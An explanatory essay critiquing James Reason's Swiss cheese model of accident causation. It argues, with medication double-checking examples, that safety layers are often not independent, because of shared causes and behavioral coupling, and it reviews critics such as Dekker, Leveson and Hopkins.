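# When Safety Layers Affect One Another: A Critique of the Swiss Cheese Model

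## What is the Swiss cheese model, and what would make its layers independent?

The Swiss cheese model explains accidents in systems with many safeguards by comparing each safeguard to a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident happens when a hazard passes through the holes in every slice. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model from the late 1980s onward, and it became one of the best-known ideas in safety work, from aviation and nuclear power to medicine. Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026) write in *Reason, James, 1938-2025*, a memoir for the British Academy, that his gift for explaining his theories transformed the work of safety professionals.

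The Swiss cheese model is appealing partly because a hospital with three imperfect checks between a mistake and a patient ought to be much safer than a hospital with one. How much safer depends on how the checks affect one another.

### The parts of the model

Suppose a hospital ward stocks a blood thinner in two strengths, and a pharmacy technician puts a vial of the wrong strength in the ward's tray. Several layers, meaning safeguards of any kind, could keep that vial from reaching a patient. A pharmacist checks the tray before it leaves the pharmacy. A nurse checks the vial against the doctor's order before drawing up the dose. A second nurse checks the first one's work. These layers all rely on people, but in *Human error*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, Reason (2000) also counts engineered layers, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, as well as procedures and administrative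 controls.

Every layer has holes, weaknesses that a hazard can pass through. The pharmacist may be in a hurry, or someone may interrupt the nurse halfway through reading the label. Unlike the holes in real cheese, Reason writes, these are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one layer normally does no harm, because another layer stops the hazard. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many layers line up for a moment and open a path from hazard to victim. Reason calls this path a trajectory of accident opportunity.

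Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules. The nurse who draws up the dose without reading the whole label commits an active failure, and the effects of such failures are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures created earlier, and they lie dormant until something else combines with them. The hospital's buyer may have chosen a manufacturer that prints nearly identical labels for both strengths, and a manager may have cut the night staff. Latent conditions can provoke errors through fatigue or time pressure, and can leave lasting holes in the defenses, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason thinks they deserve most of the attention because a hospital can find the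 look-alike vials before anyone gets hurt but can hardly predict which nurse will misread one, or when.

The holes in two layers can line up easily. *Double-Checking*, David U's 2003 column on medication safety in a Canadian pharmacy journal, describes a real case in which a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but he misread the 0.68 on the screen as the number he expected and missed the tenfold error.

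### Where the picture came from

The idea of stacking safeguards is older than the Swiss cheese model. Engineers call it defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. According to a post from the US nuclear regulator, *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016), the concept emerged from the trench warfare of the First World War and in the 1950s became the leading concept for protecting the public from reactor accidents.

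Reason came to it by studying human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, traces his interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when a howling cat distracted him and he spooned cat food into the teapot. He went on to collect similar everyday slips, and after the disasters of the 1980s he turned to how organizations fail. At that stage he used a medical metaphor, comparing latent failures to "resident pathogens" that are already in the body but cause disease only when combined with outside factors such as stress (Reason, 1990, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*).

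The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Reason recalled that one evening in 1987, in a pub, Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes in the 1990 paper represent decision makers, line management, the preconditions of work (equipment, skills, motivation), the work itself and, finally, the defenses, so not all of them are safeguards. The effects of a bad decision on the first plane change form as they pass through the others. Poor training, for instance, becomes ignorance of the system in the control room and then an unsafe act.

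Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason was delighted with the name, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The absent minded professor who made a safer world* (2025). He published the best-known version in the BMJ in 2000, simplifying the diagram for doctors, who had less background in the study of human error than pilots or reactor engineers. It shows only slices, holes and an arrow, with the words "hazards" and "losses" at the two ends. The article's text explains active failures and latent conditions, but the diagram does not distinguish them, as Larouzee and Le Coze point out. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, noted that the 2000 version also dropped the causal pathways leading to the weaknesses, which the 1997 version had shown.

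### What independence buys

Some definitions make the arithmetic of layers exact. A layer's miss rate is the share of hazards that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate of a stack is the share that every layer fails to stop. Layers are independent when a miss by one says nothing about whether another will miss, and in that case the joint miss rate is the product of the separate ones:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

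If the pharmacist and the two nurses each miss 10% of wrong vials, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 wrong vials, 100 get past the pharmacist, 10 of those get past the first nurse, and 1 gets past the second nurse and reaches a patient.

The first nurse sees only the hundred vials that the pharmacist missed, not the full thousand. The calculation assumes that she catches ninety of them, as if the hundred had been drawn at random. Her miss rate on these leftover vials is her conditional miss rate. Independence means that this rate equals her ordinary miss rate of 10%, however well the earlier layer has filtered out the obvious cases.

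People want the layers to be independent because then nobody has to build a single check that misses only one vial in a thousand. Such a check would be hard to build and hard to prove, since a tester would need many thousands of trials to see more than a handful of misses. A hundred or so trials will show roughly whether a check misses 10%. If the layers are independent, the hospital can test each one separately with few trials, multiply the miss rates, and claim a level of safety it has never observed directly.

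Writers on medication safety do reason this way. The column by David U reprints an article which takes from research that people find about 95% of mistakes when they check someone else's work. A pharmacy that makes errors in 5% of cases should then let through 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, runs the same sum from a worse start and gets from 10% down to 0.5%. (The first number in both sums is the rate at which errors arise, not the miss rate of a layer, but the multiplication needs the same assumption.)

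There is some reason to doubt the 95% figure. In the studies that ISMP lists, checkers caught 95% of the errors that researchers had planted in medication carts and sample orders. In a simulation of wrong-patient errors, the second nurse caught 80% when her checklist prompted her to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it did not. A layer's miss rate therefore depends on the kind of error and the conditions. A single figure for "double checking" averages over easy and hard cases, and the hard ones are likely to be overrepresented among the errors that the first check misses.

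Independence also takes effort. ISMP's guidance on double checks asks the second person to work from the original order, without knowing the first person's result. A nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has already told her colleague what to expect. Yet ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

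### Two ways the multiplication can fail

Suppose the two nurses follow the guidance exactly, working apart without knowing what the other found. They still read the same vial, and because its label makes the strong version look like the weak one, both misread it for the same reason. This is shared-cause dependence, in which one cause, or one kind of difficult case, opens holes in several layers at once. If the label causes all of the first nurse's misses and the second nurse makes the same mistake every time, together they miss 10% of wrong vials, the same as the first nurse alone, rather than the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent.

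John Senders, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto whom David U consulted, distinguished endogenous errors from exogenous ones. Endogenous errors arise within one person's mind, like a slip in arithmetic, and a second person will rarely make the same one. Exogenous errors come from something in the task or display, such as a decimal point that is hard to see, so both checkers will probably make them. Keeping the checkers apart guards against endogenous errors but not exogenous ones.

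The shared cause can also be a situation. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes three safeguards against operating on the wrong side of the body: marking the side on the X-ray, signing the site when the surgeon and patient first meet, and checking the records and the mark again in the operating room. In an emergency, all three may fail at once, which safety analysts call a common failure mode. The technologist may hurry and mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon arrives, and the team may have no time for the final check.

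Even if the label is perfectly clear, the first nurse may glance at it instead of reading it because she knows a colleague will check after her. Nothing in her surroundings misleads her, but she performs worse because another layer is there. This is behavioral coupling, a change in how one layer performs because another layer is present, trusted or changed. It can also affect the second check, as when the second nurse signs without looking because she trusts the first. ISMP finds both patterns among the common themes of failed double checks and calls them diffusion of responsibility and excessive trust. It adds deference to authority, where the checker suspects an error but lets a senior colleague talk her out of it.

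To tell the two causes apart, suppose the first nurse works alone and knows that nobody will check her work. She would misread the label as often as before if the label was the problem, but less often if the problem was coupling.

A shared cause can make it a mistake to multiply the layers' miss rates even when each rate is accurate, whereas with behavioral coupling the multiplication may be fine but the rates wrong. Suppose the first nurse misses 10% of wrong vials when she works alone and 30% when she knows a colleague will follow, while the second nurse always misses 10%. If their misses are random with respect to each other, the pair miss 3%, three times the 1% a tester would predict from examining each nurse alone. Yet the nurses are still independent in the strict sense, because a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. An analyst who searched their records for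 correlated errors would find none. The two problems need different names because checking whether layers fail together would not reveal this one.

They also need different fixes. A hospital can deal with the confusing label by replacing it or by adding a barcode scanner, which is unaffected by how the print looks. Neither change gives the first nurse a reason to stop relying on the second nurse.

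Coupling between layers is not always harmful. ISMP reports a simulation in which nurses checking alone caught 54% of wrong vials and double checks caught all of them. For errors in weight-based doses, single checks caught 9% and double checks caught 33%. Two independent checkers, each as good as the single nurses, would have caught about 79% of the wrong vials and 17% of the dose errors, so the double checks did better than independence predicts. One simulation is thin evidence, but people may take more care when they check together, or notice things that neither would notice alone. The critique of the Swiss cheese model concerns the opposite case, where adding or trusting one layer makes another worse.

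A single accident is seldom enough to show how the layers' failures were related, or whether they were related at all. In the interferon case, the second pharmacist redid the whole calculation, so he had not become less careful. The screen may have displayed decimal points badly, which would be a shared cause if it also contributed to the first pharmacist's typing error. Or the two errors may have been unrelated. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing error rates over many cases, with and without the second check.

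### What the picture leaves out

The BMJ diagram shows neither relation. It doesn't mark two holes as having the same cause, or suggest that a slice might change when another is added beside it. Readers have to infer how the layers are related, and the natural inference is that the holes line up by chance. Perneger summarized the model this way, with holes that open and close at random and harm that follows when all of them happen to align. He surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them in healthcare quality and policy. Asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. None of the answer options mentioned that a new slice could open holes in its neighbors. AHRQ does caution that the picture may give a false impression of independence, though its example, the emergency, is a shared cause.

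Reason's theory may still contain what the diagram omits. In his 2000 article, he states that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, which is close to saying that layers can fail together from a shared cause. To find out whether he also allowed for one layer weakening because another is present, one would need to check his other writings and later versions of the model.

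## What do critics say the model gets wrong about layers, and are they right?

Critics have said for more than twenty years that the Swiss cheese model misdescribes how layers relate to one another, though two of their best-known complaints contradict each other. The model's defenders have answered some complaints well but have barely addressed others.

### Layers that erode one another

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker raised the objection closest to the case of the two nurses. In his 2002 book *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, he wrote that layers are neither constant nor independent, and that they can "interact, support or erode one another". The first nurse, who glances at the label because a colleague will check after her, is an example of erosion. The ISMP simulation, in which double checks did better than two independent checkers would have done, looks like an example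 of support. The model draws layers as a row of fixed slices, so it doesn't show either effect.

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he argued in 2006 that people who think of an organization as a set of independent parts may work on the quality of each part and neglect the whole. A hospital that thought this way would measure the pharmacist and each nurse separately and retrain whoever missed the most errors, without considering how the retraining affected the others. But if everyone on the ward knows that the second nurse has become excellent at spotting wrong vials, the first nurse has more reason to glance at a vial instead of checking it carefully.

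Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, wrote the most detailed reply to Dekker for a volume in Reason's honor. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, responds to a later book of Dekker's, from 2015, which treats the Swiss cheese model as the product of a "Cartesian-Newtonian" world view. On this view, Dekker says, causes and effects must match in size, and someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future. Hopkins replies that Newton's laws imply no such match (a light pull on a trigger can kill someone) and that investigators who use the model aren't trying to predict anything. He may well be right on both counts, but these points have little to do with whether layers erode one another, and he doesn't discuss Dekker's 2002 passage.

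### Independent layers or falling dominoes

In a 2011 article that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson called the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model, with slices in place of dominoes. She also said that it assumes the layers are independent, with some randomness in whether their holes line up.

The domino model comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five dominoes, each knocking over the next: the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident, and the injury. Hopkins points out that Heinrich didn't believe this strictly. Heinrich wrote that a person with inherited faults doesn't always act unsafely, and that an unsafe act doesn't always cause an accident.

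Leveson's two charges, that the model is a row of dominoes and that it assumes independent layers, are hard to combine. In a row of dominoes each fall causes the next, so if the pharmacist missed a wrong vial, both nurses would be certain to miss it too, and their conditional miss rate would be 100%. If the layers are independent, that rate stays at the nurses' ordinary 10%, so no stack can fit both descriptions. Leveson might have meant only the weaker claim that the domino and Swiss cheese models both arrange events in a line. But in her 2011 book, as Hopkins quotes it, she describes chains of failures "each directly causing or leading to the next one".

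Hopkins answers the domino criticism well. He distinguishes sufficient causes, which bring about an outcome if nothing else changes, from necessary causes, which he also calls "but-for" causes, without which it would not have happened. The first domino's fall is sufficient to make the last one fall. In the Swiss cheese model, each layer's failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, because the next layer will normally stop the hazard. His answer works even for the simple picture in the BMJ, where a hole in one slice doesn't affect the slice behind it.

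The charge about independence is harder to dismiss. In the main text, Hopkins explains why layers protect so well: ideally, they are independent and each seldom fails, so the chance that all of them fail at once is exceedingly small. He concedes in a footnote that layers are often not fully independent, but says this "is not the fault of the model". He also accepts that some real accidents behave like dominoes, with the collapse of one layer causing the rest to collapse, and cites his own account of the Gulf of Mexico blowout.

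Whether the model is at fault depends on what people use it for. Hopkins is right when the model is used to investigate a single past accident, because the investigator doesn't need the layers to be independent. If a wrong vial reached a patient, the pharmacist and both nurses missed it, and a catch by any one of them would have prevented the harm, whether or not their misses were related.

But he also says that finding the but-for causes lets investigators make recommendations that should reduce the likelihood of similar accidents. That prediction needs an extra assumption, so an investigator could identify every but-for cause correctly and still recommend the wrong thing. It may be true of one accident that the patient would have been unharmed if a third nurse had checked the vial properly. But predicting that a third check will make the ward safer also requires assuming that the pharmacist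 and the first two nurses will go on checking about as carefully as before. If they relax, the third check protects less than the hospital expects, and a poor third check could leave the ward less safe than it was.

### "Complex linear"

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, sorted accident models into three groups in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004). As Larouzee and Le Coze summarize him, simple linear models explain an accident as a sequence of events, and prevention means eliminating the causes in that sequence. Complex linear models explain an accident as a combination of latent conditions and unsafe acts, and prevention means strengthening the layers. Hollnagel put the Swiss cheese model in this group. The third group, systemic models, describes accidents in which causes and effects act on each other.

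Recent reviews still use this label. A 2023 review, *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks*, classifies the Swiss cheese model as a complex linear model. A 2025 review, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, groups it with Heinrich's dominoes as a "chain-of-event" model, although Hopkins had explained two years earlier why the two models differ.

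Larouzee and Le Coze counter that the Swiss cheese model is systemic, because it covers the whole organization, up to the senior managers whose decisions create latent conditions. They suggest that it shows these managers' influence better than some later models do, including those by Hollnagel and his colleagues.

Larouzee and Le Coze are right that the model is "systemic" in the sense that it covers the whole organization, but their reply doesn't answer critics who use the word to mean that the parts act back on one another. They come close to saying this themselves. They write that Reason's resident pathogens suggest a loose connection between people's errors and the organization's accidents. They say the rival approach, which they trace to Jens Rasmussen, a researcher who studied how people adapt to their work, is more explicit about circular causes.

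Coupling can easily be circular. The first nurse relies on the second to catch her mistakes, and the second trusts the first nurse's signature. Each has a reason to check less as long as the other seems reliable, and after several months without an accident, both will. An investigator could list every latent condition and unsafe act on the ward and still miss this loop. But plenty of accidents involve no loop. If everybody misread a look-alike label, a "linear" account is adequate, and the hospital should change the label. Hollnagel's classification identifies something the model lacks, but not how often the lack matters.

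### The missing relations

James Luxhøj and Kimberlee Kauffeld complained in 2003 that the model doesn't specify how causal factors are related, which limits its use in practice. Larouzee and Le Coze group them with several other writers who find the model too generic. Some wanted to see how organizational, local and individual factors are linked. Others, including Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a classification of human error for aviation accidents, wanted guidance on what the slices and holes would be in a real case.

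Leveson says that the model assumes the layers are independent, whereas Luxhøj and Kauffeld say that it doesn't specify how they are related. Their description fits the BMJ picture better, since the drawing doesn't show whether the layers are independent. The practical result can be the same, though, because readers who see no relations between the layers tend to assume that chance is at work. Perneger, for example, writes that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action".

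Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model succeeded because it is loose, which let people in different professions share the same picture and adapt it to their own work. They quote the poet Paul Valéry, who said that what is simple is always wrong and what is not simple is unusable. This is a fair defense of using the picture to start a discussion about an accident, but a poor one of using it to decide whether to add another check. Larouzee and Le Coze also report that only half of the people in Perneger's survey correctly read the arrow as a path leading to an accident, while the rest thought it led to an error. If people disagree about the picture's one arrow, they are unlikely to agree about relations between layers that the picture doesn't show.

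### What each side would draw

Much of this dispute is about words like "linear" and "systemic", and it becomes clearer if each side draws arrows to show what affects what. An arrow from the organization to several layers represents a shared cause. For example, the hospital's buyer chose look-alike vials, which made the pharmacist and both nurses more likely to misread them. An arrow from one layer to another represents behavioral coupling, as when the first nurse is less careful because the second nurse is there.

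The BMJ picture has neither kind of arrow. Larouzee and Le Coze's main argument is that, as far as they know, the critics attack only that picture and neglect the other versions that Reason published. They overstate this a little. Their own list of critics includes Shappell and Wiegmann, whose report came out in February 2000, a month before the BMJ article. Hopkins also says that Leveson had read Reason's 1997 book, which contains a fuller version.

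Still, the argument works for shared causes. Critics who say that Reason overlooked them are right about the BMJ picture but wrong about his theory. A 1993 version has a path directly from managers' decisions to the layers of defense. The fuller 1997 version, which Hopkins takes as his starting point, traces the layers' failures to conditions in the workplace and the organization. Hopkins gives the example of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, where neither crew did anything unsafe and both accidents resulted from decisions that managers made before launch.

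The version of the model that comes nearest to showing behavioral coupling dates from 1995 and has two-way arrows for feedback within the organization. Those arrows could show one layer affecting another through management. Suppose managers see that a new barcode scanner catches most wrong vials, so they cut the night staff, and the nurses' checks get worse. But a nurse may also check less carefully because she knows a colleague will check after her, and no manager need be involved. As Larouzee and Le Coze describe the drawing, it shows relations between levels of an organization, which leaves no obvious place for an arrow between two nurses doing the same job. They add that Reason quickly abandoned this version and that they know of no later publication that used it, so it is hard to blame critics for neglecting it.

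In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) attributes accidents to inadequate control over hazards and wants investigators to ask why the whole "safety control structure" failed to prevent the loss. She would draw this structure instead of a stack of layers. It includes people and organizations as well as equipment, and its parts act on one another, so a diagram of it can readily show one safeguard affecting another.

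She also gives a very good example of coupling, although she uses it to argue that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. Suppose her husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so she never checks the gas level. One day he doesn't fill it, and she ends up stranded. Two layers were meant to protect against an empty tank, his filling it and her checking it, but she didn't check because he was so reliable. The first layer had therefore created a hole in the second, which had been there for as long as she had trusted him to fill the tank. Someone who drew this as Swiss cheese would show only two holes that happened to line up on an unlucky day.

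The critics also would not all draw the same diagram. Much of Leveson's *Safety III* attacks Hollnagel, whom she accuses of refuting positions that nobody holds, and Hopkins makes the same accusation about her criticism of Reason. Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that some critics wanted to build a reputation or to sell consulting services in place of an established product, though they note that Reason had a consulting business too. These suspicions may be correct, but they don't help decide whether the diagram should have an arrow between the nurses.

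### The model in everyday use

Most people who use the model have probably never seen the 1993 or 1995 versions, but they have seen slices with holes, often many times. Perneger quotes Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, who told a US government committee in 2000 that six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams at a conference he attended.

NHS Wales' *Reasons Swiss Cheese Safety Model Toolkit* shows how using the model this way can obscure the relations between layers. It defines the slices as defenses built into a system and gives culture, education and training as examples. These are odd choices, because poor training makes the pharmacist and both nurses worse at every check that might catch a wrong vial. Training therefore belongs at the start of an arrow that reaches several layers. If a hospital draws training as its own slice, a shared cause looks like one more independent safeguard.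 If the hospital then multiplied miss rates, it would count the benefit of training twice, once in the nurses' performance and once as a separate layer.

The guide also explains, as Reason does, that an error that gets through one hole usually does no harm because other defenses remain. This is often true, but a nurse who counts on those defenses might glance at a label instead of reading it.

The domino criticism is wrong, although reviewers keep repeating it. The criticism that the model assumes independent layers is unfair to Reason's theory, at least for shared causes, but fair to much everyday use of the model. Dekker's objection holds up best. Neither the BMJ picture nor the fuller drawing that Hopkins defends has an arrow from one layer to another, and Hopkins admits in a footnote that layers do affect one another.

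### Hot cheese

In *Hot cheese*, a paper on harm to patients, Li and Thimbleby tried to repair the model by making its layers active and changeable while keeping the memorable image. In their version, the cheese is hot and drips, and each drip is a new hazard created by a layer itself. For instance, a pharmacist checking a tray might relabel it and put the wrong label on a correct vial. Li and Thimbleby warn that adding defenses may therefore add hazards.

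*Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "force" as the pressure of errors that earlier layers have let through, and a "loophole" as a weakness that lets them through the next layer too. Whatever drips or leaks collects in a "fondue pot", which stands for the accident reports a hospital can study for early warnings.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to hospital billing in China, where they interviewed 22 staff members at five hospitals. Insurers there pay by the category of a case, so a different main diagnosis can change what the hospital earns. Hospitals train doctors in the coding rules to prevent mistakes. Liu and colleagues count this training as a possible drip because it can also teach doctors how to pick better-paid categories without anyone noticing.

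Drips add something the Swiss cheese model lacks, which is a way for a safety layer to cause harm. An ordinary slice either stops a hazard or lets it through, so adding one can't make things worse. An added layer of hot cheese can, for example, catch five errors and introduce six. The layers in front of it can't catch the new errors, which start behind them. Liu and colleagues add that such errors may be especially dangerous because people don't expect a safeguard to cause them.

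But drips, the new errors that safeguards introduce, don't capture behavioral coupling. When the first nurse relaxes because a colleague will check after her, the same wrong vials arrive, but more of them get past her. The influence also runs from the later check back to the earlier one, while drips fall on the layers that follow. A hospital could count every error its safeguards introduce without learning that the first nurse had relaxed. A loophole comes closer, since the second nurse has one if she signs without looking. But the hospital would still need to know whether she was tired or trusted her colleague, and the model marks both cases the same way.

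Liu and colleagues' version doesn't have an arrow for shared causes either. Its first slice is the hospital's organizational environment, including financial pressure and performance pay. Yet they define pressure from leaders as affecting both the doctors who choose the codes and the coders who review them, which makes it a shared cause of failure in the next two layers. They also chose the hot cheese model before the interviews and sorted the answers to fit it. Their study can therefore illustrate the model, but it can't show that investigators understand accidents better with the hot cheese model than with the cold one.

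## What did Reason himself say about layers that weaken or shift?

Reason wrote several times that one safeguard can weaken another, starting in 1990, ten years before the BMJ diagram. He put these warnings in the text around his models or in separate models with other metaphors, but never in the row of slices. In most of them, one safeguard affects another through managers or the whole organization. Examples of a check that gets worse because of the check next to it, as the first nurse's does, are harder to find in his work, though he came close to describing one in 2008 when he wrote about a rubber band.

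### More defenses, less understanding

In 1990, Reason published the book *Human Error* and a Royal Society paper that compared latent failures to resident pathogens. In the paper, he credits engineers with an enormous achievement in making many dangerous technologies largely proof against any single failure, whether of a part or a person. But he adds that this "carries a penalty", because elaborate defenses in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it. Computers run the process, and for much of the time the operators do little more than check that it stays within limits.

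This is already a claim about how layers relate. The automatic layers change the job of the human one, so a problem that gets past the machines reaches people who understand the plant less well than they would have without automation. Suppose a dispensing machine fills a ward's trays, and after a few years the nurses no longer know which drugs come in look-alike vials. They may read labels as carefully as ever, but they have become worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

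Reason also assumes that complex, opaque systems contain more latent conditions, and that simple systems need fewer of them to have an accident because they have fewer defenses. But he has just said that defenses make a system opaque. A new layer should therefore add a barrier against the hazard and also add latent conditions that can open holes in the existing layers. Reason doesn't say which effect is larger, and the Swiss cheese picture shows only the added barrier.

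Safeguards can also reassure managers who should be worried. Reason writes that senior people may blame a bad safety record on careless or incompetent operators, and that they frequently support this view by listing all the safety devices and procedures they have put in place. Relying on that list keeps them from finding out what is wrong. For example, after a patient gets the wrong drug, a hospital director who can point to a pharmacist, two nurses and a scanner may conclude that somebody wasn't paying attention and never check the labels.

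Reason attributes a significant number of accidents to operators who disabled defenses, knowingly or not, to pursue goals that seemed sensible at the time. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. Later, as they improvised with an increasingly unstable reactor, they disabled its remaining defenses. Anyone who had multiplied the separate failure rates of those safety systems would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them all. But this looks more like a shared cause than coupling, because the operators were trying to carry out a test and one safety system after another was in the way. Nothing in Reason's account suggests that they switched off one system because they trusted the next.

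The 1990 paper also gives a good example of layers that strengthen each other. Researchers at Berkeley had studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few failures, including the American air traffic control system. They noticed that when a controller has unusually many aircraft on the screen, supervisors and other controllers gather around and watch for danger points. If they find one, they point at it, usually without speaking, and they drift away when the load eases. The extra checking appears because the first layer is under strain, which is the opposite of what happens when the two nurses rely on each other. Reason admired this practice and wondered whether an organization could build it in from the start, but he didn't add it to his model of accidents.

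### One decision, many holes

Reason added the direct path from managers' decisions to the defenses in 1993, in one of the versions known as Mark II. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he did so after studying many accident reports. He later wrote that unsafe acts at the front line are "not essential – though common" for creating gaps in the defenses.

Reason cites a nuclear industry analysis of 180 reports from 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Faulty procedures or documents accounted for 43% of the human performance problems, or roughly 22% of all root causes. A faulty procedure is a typical shared cause, since it can mislead everyone who follows it.

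Reason described this using terms from his colleague Patrick Hudson. Poor training is a failure "type", and the many particular weaknesses it produces are its "tokens". Fixing the type could eliminate a large class of tokens, but trying to fix them one at a time is futile because most unsafe acts are unforeseeable. If a hospital retrained only the nurse who most recently misread a label, the other two layers would still have the same hole.

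Reason made the point about shared causes most directly in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998). He argues that because culture pervades the organization, it is uniquely suited to "creating and sustaining the co-linear gaps" that an accident has to pass through, meaning that the holes line up because the same culture made all of them.

These are all shared causes, and none of them makes one layer directly affect another. Reason's view of remedies may help explain why. In the 1997 book, Reason says that most effective solutions to human performance problems are a matter for technical managers and regulators more than for psychologists, because they concern the conditions under which people work. Someone who holds that view will naturally trace each hole back to the managers who set those conditions, and is less likely to ask what the nurses expect of each other.

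### Safety gains spent on output

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) follows a chapter on "Defeating the defences" with one on "Dangerous defences". Operators can defeat a sound defense, as they did at Chernobyl, whereas a dangerous defense is a safeguard that itself adds to the risk. The opacity he described in 1990 is one example. The new errors that Li and Thimbleby later drew as drips of hot cheese would be another.

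The book also discusses at length how organizations balance production and protection. A hospital has to treat patients and keep them safe, and both take staff, money and time. Reason had written in 1990 that the two goals are compatible in the long run but compete in the short run, and that production tends to win. Managers who spend money on output can be fairly sure of the result and see it quickly. The information they get about safety is intermittent and often misleading, and they may find it convincing only after a major accident or a string of smaller ones.

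This gives managers a reason to use a safety gain to increase output. Suppose 1,000 wrong vials reach the ward each year, and two nurses check each of them. If each nurse misses 10% and their misses are independent, ten wrong vials get to patients. The hospital buys a scanner that also misses 10%, and the number falls to one. The managers see that the ward is now very safe and that nurses are expensive, so they drop the second nurse's check and give her more patients. The scanner and the remaining nurse then let ten vials through, as many as before the hospital bought the scanner, so the whole safety gain has gone into treating more patients.

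No nurse has become less careful in this example, and both remaining layers work as well as they did before. The managers removed an old layer because they were relying on the new one. This may be a reasonable choice if the extra patients badly need treatment and the managers know what they are giving up, but they may not know. If the scanner actually misses 20%, perhaps because it often can't read a crumpled label, twenty vials get through and the ward is less safe than it was at the start.

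Managers can also make this trade without formally removing anything. In the 1997 book, as Larouzee and Le Coze quote it, Reason observes that it is often very hard to tell the productive and protective parts of a system apart, since pilots, air traffic controllers and train drivers do both jobs. Nurses do both too, so if managers officially keep the second check but give each nurse twice as many patients, the extra work may take time away from the check, even though the diagram would still have three slices.

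### Rasmussen's stronger claim

In Reason's version, somebody near the top usually makes the trade. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people adapt to their work, argued in 1997 that no such decision is needed, because people doing their jobs under cost pressure will weaken a system's defenses, and the defenses help to hide the damage.

*Rasmussen's model of operational boundaries*, an online note that reproduces part of his argument, begins with a basic problem of defense in depth. If several defenses do the same job, violating one of them has "no immediate, visible effect". The argument then goes like this:

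1. A worker under pressure to save time or money skips a safeguard. The other defenses still hold, so nothing bad happens.
2. The saving is immediate and the lost protection is invisible, so the shortcut becomes normal practice.
3. Workers elsewhere in the system are under the same pressure, and they do the same with their own safeguards.
4. How far any of them can safely go depends on what the others have already skipped, and they can't see that.
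5. The defenses weaken together over time, until some ordinary mistake gets through all of them.

Suppose 50 wrong vials a year enter the ward's supply, and the pharmacist and both nurses each independently miss 10% of them. A patient gets a wrong vial about once in twenty years. Then the pharmacist stops checking the trays. With two layers left, the rate rises tenfold to once in two years, but he could easily work for a year or more without hearing of any harm. When the first nurse stops checking too, five patients a year get the wrong drug, whereas it would have been one every two years if the pharmacist were still checking.

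The nurse takes the same shortcut in both cases, but how risky it is depends on a pharmacist she may never meet. She could not judge the danger of skipping the check from her own experience, or from the ward's accident record until it was too late.

This is a form of behavioral coupling, but it doesn't require trust. The first nurse in the earlier example relaxed because she knew a colleague would check after her, whereas Rasmussen's pharmacist might know nothing about the nurses. He stops checking because he sees no harm from stopping, and he sees none because the nurses catch most of the errors he lets through. Without them, he would soon hear about the patients he had harmed and would presumably start checking again. So a hospital couldn't prevent this kind of coupling just by keeping its checkers apart or telling them not to rely on each other. Someone would have to find out which errors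 each layer misses and tell the people who work in it.

Reason's 1990 paper describes four feedback loops for managing safety. The first reports accidents and injuries, which he thought gave managers too little information, too late. The second would come from auditing unsafe acts. The other two would tell managers about latent failures before an accident, but organizations rarely had them in place. Information that people had quietly abandoned a check would belong in these last two loops. Reason wanted them to help managers find hidden weaknesses, while Rasmussen's argument explains why we should expect those weaknesses to keep growing.

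Reason took a good deal from Rasmussen, mostly from earlier work. He sorted the types of human error by Rasmussen's three levels of mental activity, which run from automatic skill through the use of rules to reasoning from knowledge. When he distinguished active from latent failures in 1990, he referred readers to Rasmussen and Pedersen. He also cited Rasmussen's finding that maintenance errors cause many of the problems at nuclear plants.

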